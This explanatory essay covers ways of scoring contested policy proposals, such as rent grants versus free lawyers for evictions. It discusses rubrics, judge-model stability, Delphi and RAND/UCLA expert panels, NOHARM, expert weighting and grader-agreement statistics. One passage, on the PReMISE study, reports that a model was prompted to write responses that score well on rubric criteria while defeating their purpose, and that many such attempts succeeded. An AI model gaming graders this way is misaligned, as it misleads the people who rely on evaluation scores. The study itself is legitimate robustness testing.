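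Some criteria make sense only for certain remedies. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians specified when each criterion applied. The eviction rubric could offer 4 points for comparing payment times with court dates, but only if the remedy pays out money. If A doesn't make the comparison, its score on the first expert's weights falls from 2/12 to 2/16. B pays out no money, so graders should leave the criterion out of its total, which stays at 9/12. If they counted the criterion as unmet, B would fall to 9/16 for omitting something irrelevant. Conditions make the scoring fairer, but they also mean that A and B are scored on different criteria. A vague proposal may also fail to trigger conditions that a detailed one would.

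Finally, the rubric could reward a proposal for describing the disagreement fairly. WHBench has a criterion for handling evolving evidence, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says a good health response should, among other things, explain uncertainty without overstating confidence. For evictions, a criterion like "acknowledges uncertainty" would be too easy to satisfy with a stock sentence. A better criterion would require the proposal to give the main reason some experts prefer the other remedy and the evidence that would change its recommendation.

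Even that criterion rewards balance whether or not the evidence is balanced, and someone has to decide beforehand which questions count as contested. If a large trial settled one of these questions next year, graders using the old rubric would deduct 6 points from a proposal that reported the result with justified confidence.

### Testing whether the scores are stable

Criteria like these are only useful if graders can apply them consistently. HelpBench gives some idea of which kinds are hardest to apply that way. It has 450 questions, such as whether a suspicious email is a scam. For each question, one researcher drafted factual criteria and another validated them. Every rubric also included shared "delivery" criteria, such as tone and relevance. The researchers then scored one response per question and compared their scores with a judge model's (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The correlation was 0.96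 on the factual criteria, 0.78 on the delivery criteria and 0.85 overall.

Scoring tone takes more judgment than checking for a particular fact. Deciding whether a proposal describes a disagreement fairly is closer to scoring tone, so the 0.78 correlation for tone is probably the better guide for contested remedies. Even that figure may be too high, because Meiklejohn and colleagues revised the judge's instructions until its correlation with their own scores stopped improving, and they seem to have reported the result on the same set of responses. A judge can also correlate well with human scores while consistently giving scores that are too high.

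*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that several automatic methods had produced for reuse across many questions. It tested them on pairs of responses for which people had already recorded a preference. It measured whether different judge models agreed, whether the same judge picked the same winner when run again, and whether scores kept their order when the criteria were reworded.

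Rerunning the same judge changed the winner in 14% to 38% of cases, depending on the rubric. The rubric with the fewest changes did worst on the other two tests. Agreement between judges on that rubric was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who only reran the same judge would have thought this rubric was the most stable.

Stable scores can also be wrong. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Between 30% and 52% of attempts succeeded, according to a checking model. The rubric with the highest success rate also had some of the best agreement between judges. The researchers cut the rate for one of their own rubrics from 46% to 36% by rewriting its criteria, for instance to limit when they applied, and this barely reduced agreement. The true rates may be lower, because human annotators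 confirmed only about 73% of the successes they reviewed.

The researchers also had a judge use each rubric to predict which response people preferred, and its predictions were right 65% to 69% of the time. For a remedy, even a perfect score would show only that the rubric predicts which remedy people prefer.

A city could run the stability tests on its own rubric at little cost. It would have two or three judge models grade A and B several times, then reword the criteria and have them grade again, to see whether B stayed ahead. If B led in only some of the runs, the city shouldn't draw any conclusion from its lead.

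### Whose view the rubric contains

Critics object that a rubric's neutral-looking score hides its authors' view of what works. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for putting one above another. The objection is stronger when experts disagree about the question. An expert who believes free lawyers work could assign 8 points to "addresses tenants' legal defences", and B would nearly always win.

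GAPS generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines and the strength of the evidence behind them. This leaves the choice of criteria to whoever wrote the guidelines, and it won't help a city that has no guideline or has two that conflict.

Defenders of rubrics usually reply that a written rubric at least lets other people inspect the view behind it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, makes a version of this argument for a tool that scores proposals for governing AI. The tool has 31 items under five headings: national security, safety and security, antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. Each item has a percentage weight. Under safety and security, for instance, testing requirements get 25% and whistleblower protections 10%. Carvão and colleagues accept that such weights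 are contested judgements, publish their code, and invite users to substitute their own weights.

Their interviews suggest that publishing the weights isn't enough. The 24 experts they interviewed could discuss whether an item belonged in a draft rubric but found the weights too abstract to criticise. The researchers then adjusted the weights partly by analysing the text of 91 model policies and partly by their own judgement. Experts might find it easier to respond to how a weight changes the results. A housing expert may have no opinion on whether to award 3 points or 6 for stating what would show failure, but would probably have one on whether A should score higher than B.

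Readers also can't tell from the rubric how a scorer will apply it. The Harvard tool compares the meaning of each 200-word passage in a policy with the definition of each item, and uses the closest match as the policy's score on that item. It gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. With the same rubric, two commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, both gave the act 100 for antitrust, but 2.5 and 0, respectively, for industrial policy.

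Carvão and colleagues argue that their tool picks up secondary provisions that the commercial models miss. That may be true, but the tool also rated the 20 policies in its own safety set slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). They attribute this to a real overlap between the topics, though it could equally mean that the tool has trouble telling them apart.

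The tool measures a policy's relevance to each topic, not its effectiveness. It doesn't distinguish between a clause that promotes something and one that restricts it, so a policy requiring safety tests and a policy exempting companies from them could get similar scores. Several of the experts warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as its text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed five US proposals and considered whether their mechanisms would achieve their aims, which is closer to what a city choosing between A and B needs to know.

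The reply does hold for the criteria a rubric contains. Because OpenAI published HealthBench Professional's criteria, *Position* could compare them with guidelines and identify 28 that contradicted the guideline. *Does the Citation Matter?* includes a second analysis that leaves out the HealthBench criteria about seeking medical care. Neither would be possible with only a score of four out of five. But inspection is a weak safeguard against omissions, since a reader has to know about the eight-week delay to notice that no criterion covers it.

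Evaluators can reduce the authors' influence before anyone scores a proposal. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, physicians declared their conflicts of interest, and nobody with a direct conflict on a criterion made the final decision about it. By the same rule, a lawyer whose firm would be paid under B shouldn't make the final decision on a criterion about legal defences.

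The city should also calculate the scores with each expert's weights and publish all the results. If B leads under every set, the choice of weights matters little. If the order changes, as it does here, the city should report that the ranking depends on the weights and ask the experts why they chose theirs.

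## Collecting and combining the judgement of an expert panel

A rubric covers only the strengths and faults its authors anticipated. Specialists who read the finished proposal may notice others, such as a grant office that pays too late. An expert panel is a group of specialists who rate proposals under a fixed procedure for collecting and combining their judgements. The choice of procedure can change the result considerably. If the city put its housing experts in a room and asked for a verdict on remedy A (rent grants), whoever talked most would probably have too much influence.

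### The Delphi method

RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agree. The experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, and receive controlled feedback between questionnaires (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*).

In the eviction example, the organiser first asks each expert privately how many evictions A would prevent in a year. Suppose five experts answer 20, 60, 100, 200 and 300. The organiser tells all five, without giving names, that the median is 100 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 60 to 200. Then everyone answers again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites experts outside the middle half (here, those who said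 20 and 300) to defend their answers or reconsider them. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer, whether or not everyone agrees with it.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the Delphi procedure on 14 groups of students, using questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Asking people to think again without feedback brought no such gain. In one small comparison, a group that used questionnaires beat a group that talked face to face on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. Dalkey also reports an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them and the other groups on two.

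Forecasting an index is closer to the city's problem than guessing the number of telephones, but neither involves estimating what would have happened without a policy. So these results modestly support using Delphi to evaluate remedies.

### Whether to push the panel to agree

There are good reasons to want agreement. A city deciding whether to fund A needs an answer it can act on, and people may accept a decision more readily if their opinions are already close. Some disagreements should also be resolved, such as those between experts who know about the eight-week payment delay and experts who don't.

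But a panel can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose each of the five experts moves halfway towards the median of 100. Their answers are now 60, 80, 100, 150 and 200. The range has shrunk from 280 to 140, but the median is still 100. If the true effect is 250, the median is still off by 150, even though the narrower range makes the panel look much more certain.

In the experiments, how much people changed their answers depended mainly on how far those answers were from the median, and much less on how far they were from the truth. For a given spread of answers, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified.

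People who kept their first answers also tended to be more accurate from the start. When the others moved towards the group, the group's average shifted towards the answers of those who had not changed, which accounts for part of the improvement. An organiser who presses people to agree with the group may therefore remove one of the reasons Delphi works.

Anonymity protects experts from a domineering colleague, but they still see the median. Dalkey suggested telling each expert only where their own answer ranked, so that the median wouldn't become a target. It also helps to ask why people moved. An expert who lowers an estimate because of the payment delay has learned something about A. One who lowers it because the others did has added nothing, even though both changes look the same in the final spread. (Circulating experts' reasons didn't improve accuracy in the experiments, but the researchers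 never tried circulating hard new facts.)

Feedback may not reduce disagreements about values at all. Dalkey mentions some evidence that it hardly moves people who are stating personal values. If experts still disagree about A and B (free lawyers) after several rounds, more rounds are unlikely to help, and the organiser should find out whether the experts want different things.

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) rejected conventional Delphi as unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. That seems too harsh for numerical estimates of facts, where there was at least some evidence of improvement, but it is a fair warning against treating a Delphi consensus as the truth, which researchers still do. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior software engineers rank eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand, over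 three anonymous rounds, and used the final ranking as ground truth. This is defensible for code, because the researchers defined difficulty as what experienced engineers agree is difficult, but the number of evictions that A prevents doesn't depend on what housing experts agree about.

### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Doctors often have to choose treatments for patients unlike those in any trial. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a panel method for this problem in the 1980s. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) say in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* that the method's aim is "to detect when the experts agree, rather than to obtain a consensus".

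The organisers review the evidence and write a list of clinical scenarios. Each scenario specifies a patient's symptoms, history and test results closely enough that the same decision should suit everyone who fits it. A panel of seven to 15 experts, traditionally nine, then rates the treatment for each scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the expert can't judge.

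Panellists give their first ratings at home. They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, who gives each of them a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the whole panel's ratings. They discuss the scenarios they disagree on and rate each one again individually. The moderator tries to clear up disagreements that come from tiredness or misunderstanding, but doesn't try to resolve the others.

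The organisers classify the treatment for each scenario from the second set of ratings:

- appropriate: the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement
- uncertain: the median is 4 to 6, or there is disagreement at any median
- inappropriate: the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement

On a nine-member panel, disagreement means that at least three experts gave ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three gave ratings of 7 to 9. The minimum in each range rises to four experts for panels of 11 to 13 and five for panels of 14 to 16. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* describes these as the most widely used definitions.

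Suppose nine housing experts rate remedy A 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. A is uncertain because the panel disagrees, with three ratings between 1 and 3 and six between 7 and 9. The median is 7, which would make A appropriate if the panel agreed. Reporting only the median would hide the fact that a third of the panel expected A to do more harm than good.

This result depends on a single rating, though, and on how disagreement is defined. If the expert who gave A a 3 had given it a 4, only two ratings would have been at the low end and A would have been appropriate. RAND researchers also tried a strict rule under which a panel disagreed only if one expert gave a 1 and another gave a 9. By that rule, A would have been appropriate with the original ratings. A would also have been "uncertain" if all nine experts had given it a 5, so the label doesn't show whether the panel disagreed. The city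 should publish the nine ratings along with the label.

Splitting the scenario can be more useful than arguing about the rating. Fitch and colleagues advise moderators to check whether panellists are picturing different patients. Here, the three low raters may be picturing tenants who apply for a grant after their landlord has filed, so that the money arrives a month after the hearing. The six high raters may be picturing tenants who apply well before the filing. If the moderator splits the scenario this way, the panel might rate A appropriate for early applicants and inappropriate for late ones. The city would then know to either pay faster or find tenants sooner.

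The method has two limits that matter more for policy than for medicine. Panellists leave cost out of their ratings, on the principle that doctors should first judge whether a treatment does more good than harm and a wider group can then decide what to pay for. But a city that can afford either grants or lawyers, not both, has to compare what each achieves for the same money. The method also depends on the evidence it starts from. Fitch and colleagues cite a US study in which three separate panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three others did about heart procedures, where the evidence was much stronger. Contested remedies are likely to resemble hysterectomy, with weaker evidence and less agreement.

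### NOHARM and its treatment of uncertain options

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, used the RAND/UCLA scale to test medical advice from AI systems. They started from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. This produced 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Specialists also created 1,000 variants by choosing ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an addition to the patient's history.

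Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for every case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular blood test. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, rated the options. Each option received ratings from three physicians, who did not see one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747.

The scale also measures harm. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. An option counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise, the researchers lower it by one level. This rule prevents one alarmed physician from inflating the count of severe errors, but it also understates a danger that only one specialist recognised.

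The ratings of the three physicians were within two points of each other on 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This is high, but it excludes the uncertain options, where one would expect the most disagreement. Wu and colleagues had also kept only cases for which every reviewing specialist approved the recommendations. The figure therefore shows that specialists agree closely on options that are mostly settled, in cases chosen partly because specialists agreed about them. (The physicians also didn't meet and rate again, so this wasn't the full RAND/UCLA procedure.)

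A judge model matched each AI system's advice to the rated options. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A response that recommends nothing, scored for comparison, had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than every system. The same comparison would be useful in policy, because a city that rejects an imperfect remedy may be accepting 1,600 evictions a year.

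These percentages reflect what might happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, so they don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The judge was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it.

Options that experts rated 4 to 6, meaning uncertain, hardly affect the results. They have no harm level, so a model can't make a severe error by recommending or omitting one. They count a little in the benchmark's main score, F1, which combines precision (how much of the advice experts rated appropriate) with recall (how many of the appropriate options the advice included). Uncertain options have a weight of one third, compared with 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe options.

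As described, the formula gives a model that recommends one vital option and one uncertain option a precision of 24/(24 + 1/3), or about 0.99, instead of 1. A model loses nothing by leaving the uncertain option out. That is reasonable for a safety benchmark, since it would be unfair to penalise a model for taking one side of an open question. But on a problem like the city's, both A and B could be uncertain, and a model that always picked the worse remedy would score almost the same as one that always picked the better one.

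Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The researchers scored the 606 plans using the same ratings and judge they had used for the models' answers. Plans scored higher when physicians had GPT-5.4 or a free choice of resources than when they had no AI. The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone.

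Many physicians barely used GPT-5.4. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's answers to their messages.

The random assignment makes it fairly clear that access to AI raised the scores. It is less clear whether that access would have helped patients, since the score measures how well a plan fits the specialists' ratings. Language models drafted the options, so a physician's good idea might also have received no points if it wasn't among them.

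### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Delphi and RAND/UCLA panels give every member equal weight, even if some are much better at forecasting than others. Asking people how good they are doesn't solve this. Dalkey had students rate their own competence, and the subgroup that rated itself highest was never more accurate than the whole group. The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses test questions instead of self-ratings.

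The organiser collects perhaps 20 calibration questions whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For the eviction example, the answers could be the results of unpublished trials in other cities. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and one that they think has a 95% chance of being too high. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 1 of the 20 true answers should fall in the lowest range, 9 in each of the two middle ranges, and 1 in the highest.

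The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. With N questions, it starts from the statistic

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers in range i and pᵢ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

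Suppose one expert's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1. The statistic is about 0.22 and the score is 0.97. A second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers fell outside this expert's ranges, when only two should have. The statistic is about 12.4 and the score is 0.006.

Cooke also rewards informative answers, since an expert could be well calibrated while giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If the second expert is twice as informative as the first, the weights are in the ratio 0.97 to 0.012, so the first expert still gets about 99% of the weight. The organiser then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions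 for the real question, such as how many evictions A would prevent.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions rewards demonstrated accuracy over reputation, but only if the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who knows last year's court statistics may not know what effects grants have. Good questions about the effects of housing policies are scarce, and a weight based on 20 answers can depend heavily on luck. A good forecasting record also doesn't entitle an expert to more say over values, such as how much repairs matter compared with evictions.

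The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines parts of all these approaches. Experts first research the question and give private estimates, usually a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then see one another's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, weighting the experts equally or by their performance on test questions. This would suit the eviction example well, because somebody could mention the payment delay in the discussion and nobody would have to endorse the group's figure afterwards.

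### A panel with an AI member

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried using a language model to reduce a panel's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped the facilitator prepare the questions and answered them as an additional respondent. Six senior experts rated each statement on a five-point scale and explained every rating. There was only one round, so the experts didn't revise their answers in light of the group's, as they would in an ordinary Delphi.

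The facilitator then put each statement into one of four grades, using both the ratings and the reasons:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agree, for clearly shared reasons |
| Conditional | Ratings vary, but the reasons point to common conditions under which the statement holds |
| Operational | 67–74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations |
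| Divergent | Experts share neither a rating nor a line of reasoning |

With six experts, "strong" means that at least five agree and "operational" means that exactly four do. The conditional grade is the most interesting for contested remedies, because experts who rate remedy A very differently might all accept that it works when the money arrives before the hearing. That agreement is more useful than a median rating, although they could still disagree about whether this city can pay in time.

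Speed and Metwally tested the model in three ways. They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines, using only evidence that predated each one. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 statements (95%) in the results section, but 84% of 32 in the discussion. The test is weak either way, because the sources date from 2012 to 2024. Gemini may have been trained on their conclusions, and an instruction to use only older evidence can't undo that training.

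Next, six sleep specialists and Gemini answered 20 questions about insomnia. Gemini took the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a question about a newer class of drug, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. These questions came from one of the six published sources, so the same doubt about training applies.

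Two panels, each with six experts, considered statements about physical training. The panel on endurance reached some grade of consensus on 132 of 143 statements. For strength training, the facilitator graded 60 of 159 statements strong, 94 conditional and 5 operational. These grades cover all 159 statements, although the text says a few failed to reach consensus. Nearly 60% of the statements counted as consensus because the facilitator judged that the experts' reasons could be reconciled, even though their ratings varied.

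One facilitator wrote the questions, prompted Gemini, classified the reasons and settled the doubtful cases, and no second person independently checked the grades. The study also did not compare the hybrid with an ordinary Delphi panel on the same questions, or test whether people who followed the advice trained better. The four grades are worth borrowing, but the claim that the study confirms the method's robustness goes well beyond the evidence.

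### Choosing the panel, hiding the author and paying for it

The choice of panellists can determine the result. According to Fitch and colleagues, specialists who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than others do. Their manual therefore recommends a mix of specialties, regions and workplaces, and no conflicts of interest. A panel of mostly housing lawyers would probably favour B, so a panel on evictions should probably include someone from the court, someone who has run a grant office and someone who works with tenants.

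The manual also suggests avoiding people with rigid views. This makes meetings easier, but on a contested question it may exclude one side of the argument. Defining expertise by agreement creates a similar problem. Speed and Metwally found that less experienced trainers often rated statements differently from the senior panel and gave vaguer reasons, and concluded that including such people could distort the results. The vaguer reasons are a fair concern, but nobody tested whether the senior panel was right, so the different ratings aren't evidence of error.

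Panellists also shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the proposal they are rating, because their trust or distrust of AI may affect how hard they look for faults. Removing the author's name may not be enough. In the women's health benchmark described earlier, models wrote two to five times as much as experts, so length alone could identify them. The evaluator can have an editor put all proposals into the same format and length, and ask panellists afterwards to guess who wrote each one. If they guess well, the blinding has failed. The NOHARM options were short, uniform instructions. This format hides differences in style, but it also removes the reasoning, which a panel judging a housing policy would need to see.

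All this takes a lot of time and money. Fitch and colleagues estimate that an adequate review of the evidence takes at least six months of work if nobody has done one before, and the experts then have to complete their ratings at home and attend a meeting of one or two days. Delphi avoids the travel, but Speed and Metwally note that some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of their participants between rounds. A city choosing between A and B might still consider a panel worthwhile, but a developer comparing 20 models on 100 problems would have 2,000 proposals, and a nine-member panel would have to provide 18,000 ratings per round.

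Wu and colleagues got round this by having physicians rate the options once and a judge model match new advice to them. The judge agreed with physicians on the matching about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Housing experts could likewise rate components such as "pay arrears directly to the landlord" or "provide a lawyer at the first hearing" before any model was tested. But a remedy can fail because of how its parts fit together, or how they fit the city. A plan that pays arrears directly after an eight-week wait may work in a city where hearings take six months, but where hearings come sooner, the grants may arrive too late. Only someone who reads the whole plan and knows the local court would see this. A developer could use matching for most proposals and save the panel's time for a random sample and for proposals that contain something the experts haven't rated.

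## Measuring disagreement among graders and deciding what to do with it

A city's graders, whether housing experts or judge models, will sometimes give the same proposal different marks. The city then needs to know how often this happens, why, and what grade to record. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of proposals that two graders mark the same way. It can be high even when the graders agree little more often than they would by chance.

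Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 eviction proposals as pass or fail:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 84% of the 100 proposals. But if each had passed 90 at random, they would both have passed about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed about one (0.1 × 0.1), agreeing on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

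Kappa is low because the graders passed almost every proposal. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so the graders could have exceeded it by at most 18 points, and they exceeded it by two. If each had passed 50 proposals and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls high agreement with low kappa the "kappa paradox", and according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, researchers have long debated whether to use kappa for tables like this one.

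The result is less paradoxical if the city wants graders to catch bad proposals. Each grader failed ten proposals, but only two of these were failed by both, and one would be expected by chance. If the city rejected every proposal the first grader failed, switching to the second grader would change eight of the ten rejections.

Other statistics, such as Gwet's AC1, estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 is about 0.80 for the same table. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC1 as less sensitive to lopsided data and warns against comparing its values with kappa's. Since an evaluator could report either 0.11 or 0.80 for the same marks, it is better to publish the table, or at least report agreement on passes and fails separately. In this table, 91% of "pass" marks were matched by the other grader, but only 20% of "fail" marks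 were.

Krippendorff's alpha is more useful for panels, because it works with any number of graders and allows for missing marks. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between two marks given to the same proposal, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two marks drawn at random from the whole set. In the example, 16% of the pairs on the same proposal differ, compared with 18.1% of random pairs, so alpha is 0.12. Alpha can also take account of how far apart two marks are. If the evaluator uses squared differences on a nine-point scale, an 8 and a 7 count as a disagreement of 1, and an 8 and a 2 count as 36.

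### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

With enough marks, an evaluator can look for the sources of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* does this with the 60,896 physician judgements that OpenAI used to check HealthBench's judge model. In each, one physician judged whether a response met a criterion. The 186 physicians judged 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, and they split on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", two drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time, so alpha is a little under 0.4.

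In the study, differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in the marks, because responses meet some criteria more often than others. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4%, so replacing harsh or lenient graders would hardly help. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of split cases by just 0.06 percentage points. Neither the criterion nor the physician explains the remaining 81.8% of the variance.

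The paper treats this residual as mostly disagreement over particular cases, which overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the response itself, so the residual also includes differences in response quality that the physicians agreed about. Pairs of physicians differed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-case variance of about 0.11, and the residual is 0.148. So roughly a quarter of the residual is probably not disagreement.

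Missing information explains some of the splits. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had judged whether the conversation involved uncertainty and of what kind. The grading physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of those with missing context or ambiguous wording, making the odds of a split 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they split on 13.4% of cases, and the odds were almost the same as with no uncertainty (1.01 times as high, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25).

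This suggests that evaluators should fill gaps in the case before they hire more graders. In the eviction example, they would give everyone the court's timetable and the grant office's payment times. But the comparison wasn't an experiment, and conversations with missing context may have had criteria that are harder to mark. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate of any group, at 30%. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

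The finding about medical ambiguity is easy to misapply to contested remedies because the physicians were marking whether a response met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response describes the evidence as unclear. Similarly, housing experts who disagree about rent grants and free lawyers might agree on whether a proposal names its target group.

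Having few graders per case limits the analysis further. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the response, so nearly every split is one against one. A single split doesn't show whether one physician holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. A random pair would split 18% of the time if one in ten physicians would mark a response "not met", and 50% of the time if half would. Agreement between two physicians is also weak evidence, since random pairs from a profession divided 70 to 30 would agree 58% of the time.

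No physician marked the same case twice, so we can't use the study to separate differences between physicians from one physician's inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. In research the paper cites, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A city could learn more by having eight experts grade 25 proposals than by having two grade 100, and could repeat a few proposals to see how often experts contradict themselves.

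### When more than one mark is defensible

Graders may also differ because the form makes them choose between marks they consider equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It compares forced choice, in which a grader picks one answer, with response sets, in which a grader selects every answer that could reasonably be right.

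Suppose ten housing experts have to choose between rent grants and free lawyers, and they split five to five. The city then lets them mark both. If five accept only rent grants and five accept only free lawyers, the panel really is divided. But perhaps three accept only rent grants, one accepts only free lawyers, and six accept both, and the vote tied because four of those six picked free lawyers when they had to choose. Then nine experts would accept rent grants and seven would accept free lawyers, so the city could adopt either without much opposition from the panel.

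The two cases produce identical forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the form has a separate option for every combination, such as "either would be reasonable".

Evaluators usually choose the judge model that most often matches the human majority. But when several answers are defensible, people and models may tend to pick different ones, so how often a judge matches the majority doesn't reliably show whether it agrees with people about which answers are acceptable.

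Guerdan and colleagues tested this on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, using five judge models. One option on the original form combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the usual method selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led to the same decision as the human raters about whether to remove a comment 55% of the time. Mistral Small, the best of the five judges, did so 84% of the time.

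That figure depends on the assumption. If 20% or fewer would also have accepted "toxic", the usual method picked the best judge. If 40% would have, it picked one that was 58% worse than the best. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that the usual method's choice did as much as 31% worse. The loss varies with the task and the assumptions, but it can be large enough to justify changing the form, especially as this takes very little extra work. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form with a complete set of options was as good for selecting a judge as three ratings per item on a form with an incomplete set.

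Response sets can hide which remedy an expert thinks would work better. An expert who thinks A would prevent 300 evictions and B 200 might mark both as reasonable, and the city would not learn that the expert favors A, which is the information it most needs. The city could ask each expert for both a response set and a first choice.

### Four ways to grade a split panel

After filling the gaps and fixing the form, the city may still have a divided panel. Suppose six of the ten experts think that most evictions follow a single missed payment. They each give A a 4 out of 5 and B a 3. The other four think that many evictions would fail in court if tenants had lawyers, and they each give A a 1 and B a 5. The grades depend on how the city combines these marks:

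| Treatment | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Average mark | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of experts who preferred it | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Missed-payment school / legal-defence school | 4 / 1 | 3 / 5 |

A majority vote counts A as correct and B as wrong, just as it would if the split were ten to nothing. It also leaves out how strongly the experts feel. The six who chose A see little difference between the remedies, while the four who chose B think A is close to useless.

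The average does take the size of each gap into account, and it puts B one point ahead. This is reasonable if the marks mean the same thing to every grader. But if the four use the ends of the scale more than the six do, B may lead only because of their grading habits. The median is less affected by extreme marks, and here it puts A ahead again, 4 to 3.

Scoring against the full distribution of expert choices gives each proposal credit equal to the share of experts who preferred it. A model that proposes B gets 0.4 instead of zero, while one that proposes fining tenants who miss their hearing still gets nothing because no expert chose that. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* similarly recommends keeping the full distribution of marks so that a benchmark can distinguish a mistake from agreement with a minority of physicians. However, a model would still score highest by proposing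 A every time, so partial credit reduces the pressure to follow the majority but doesn't remove it.

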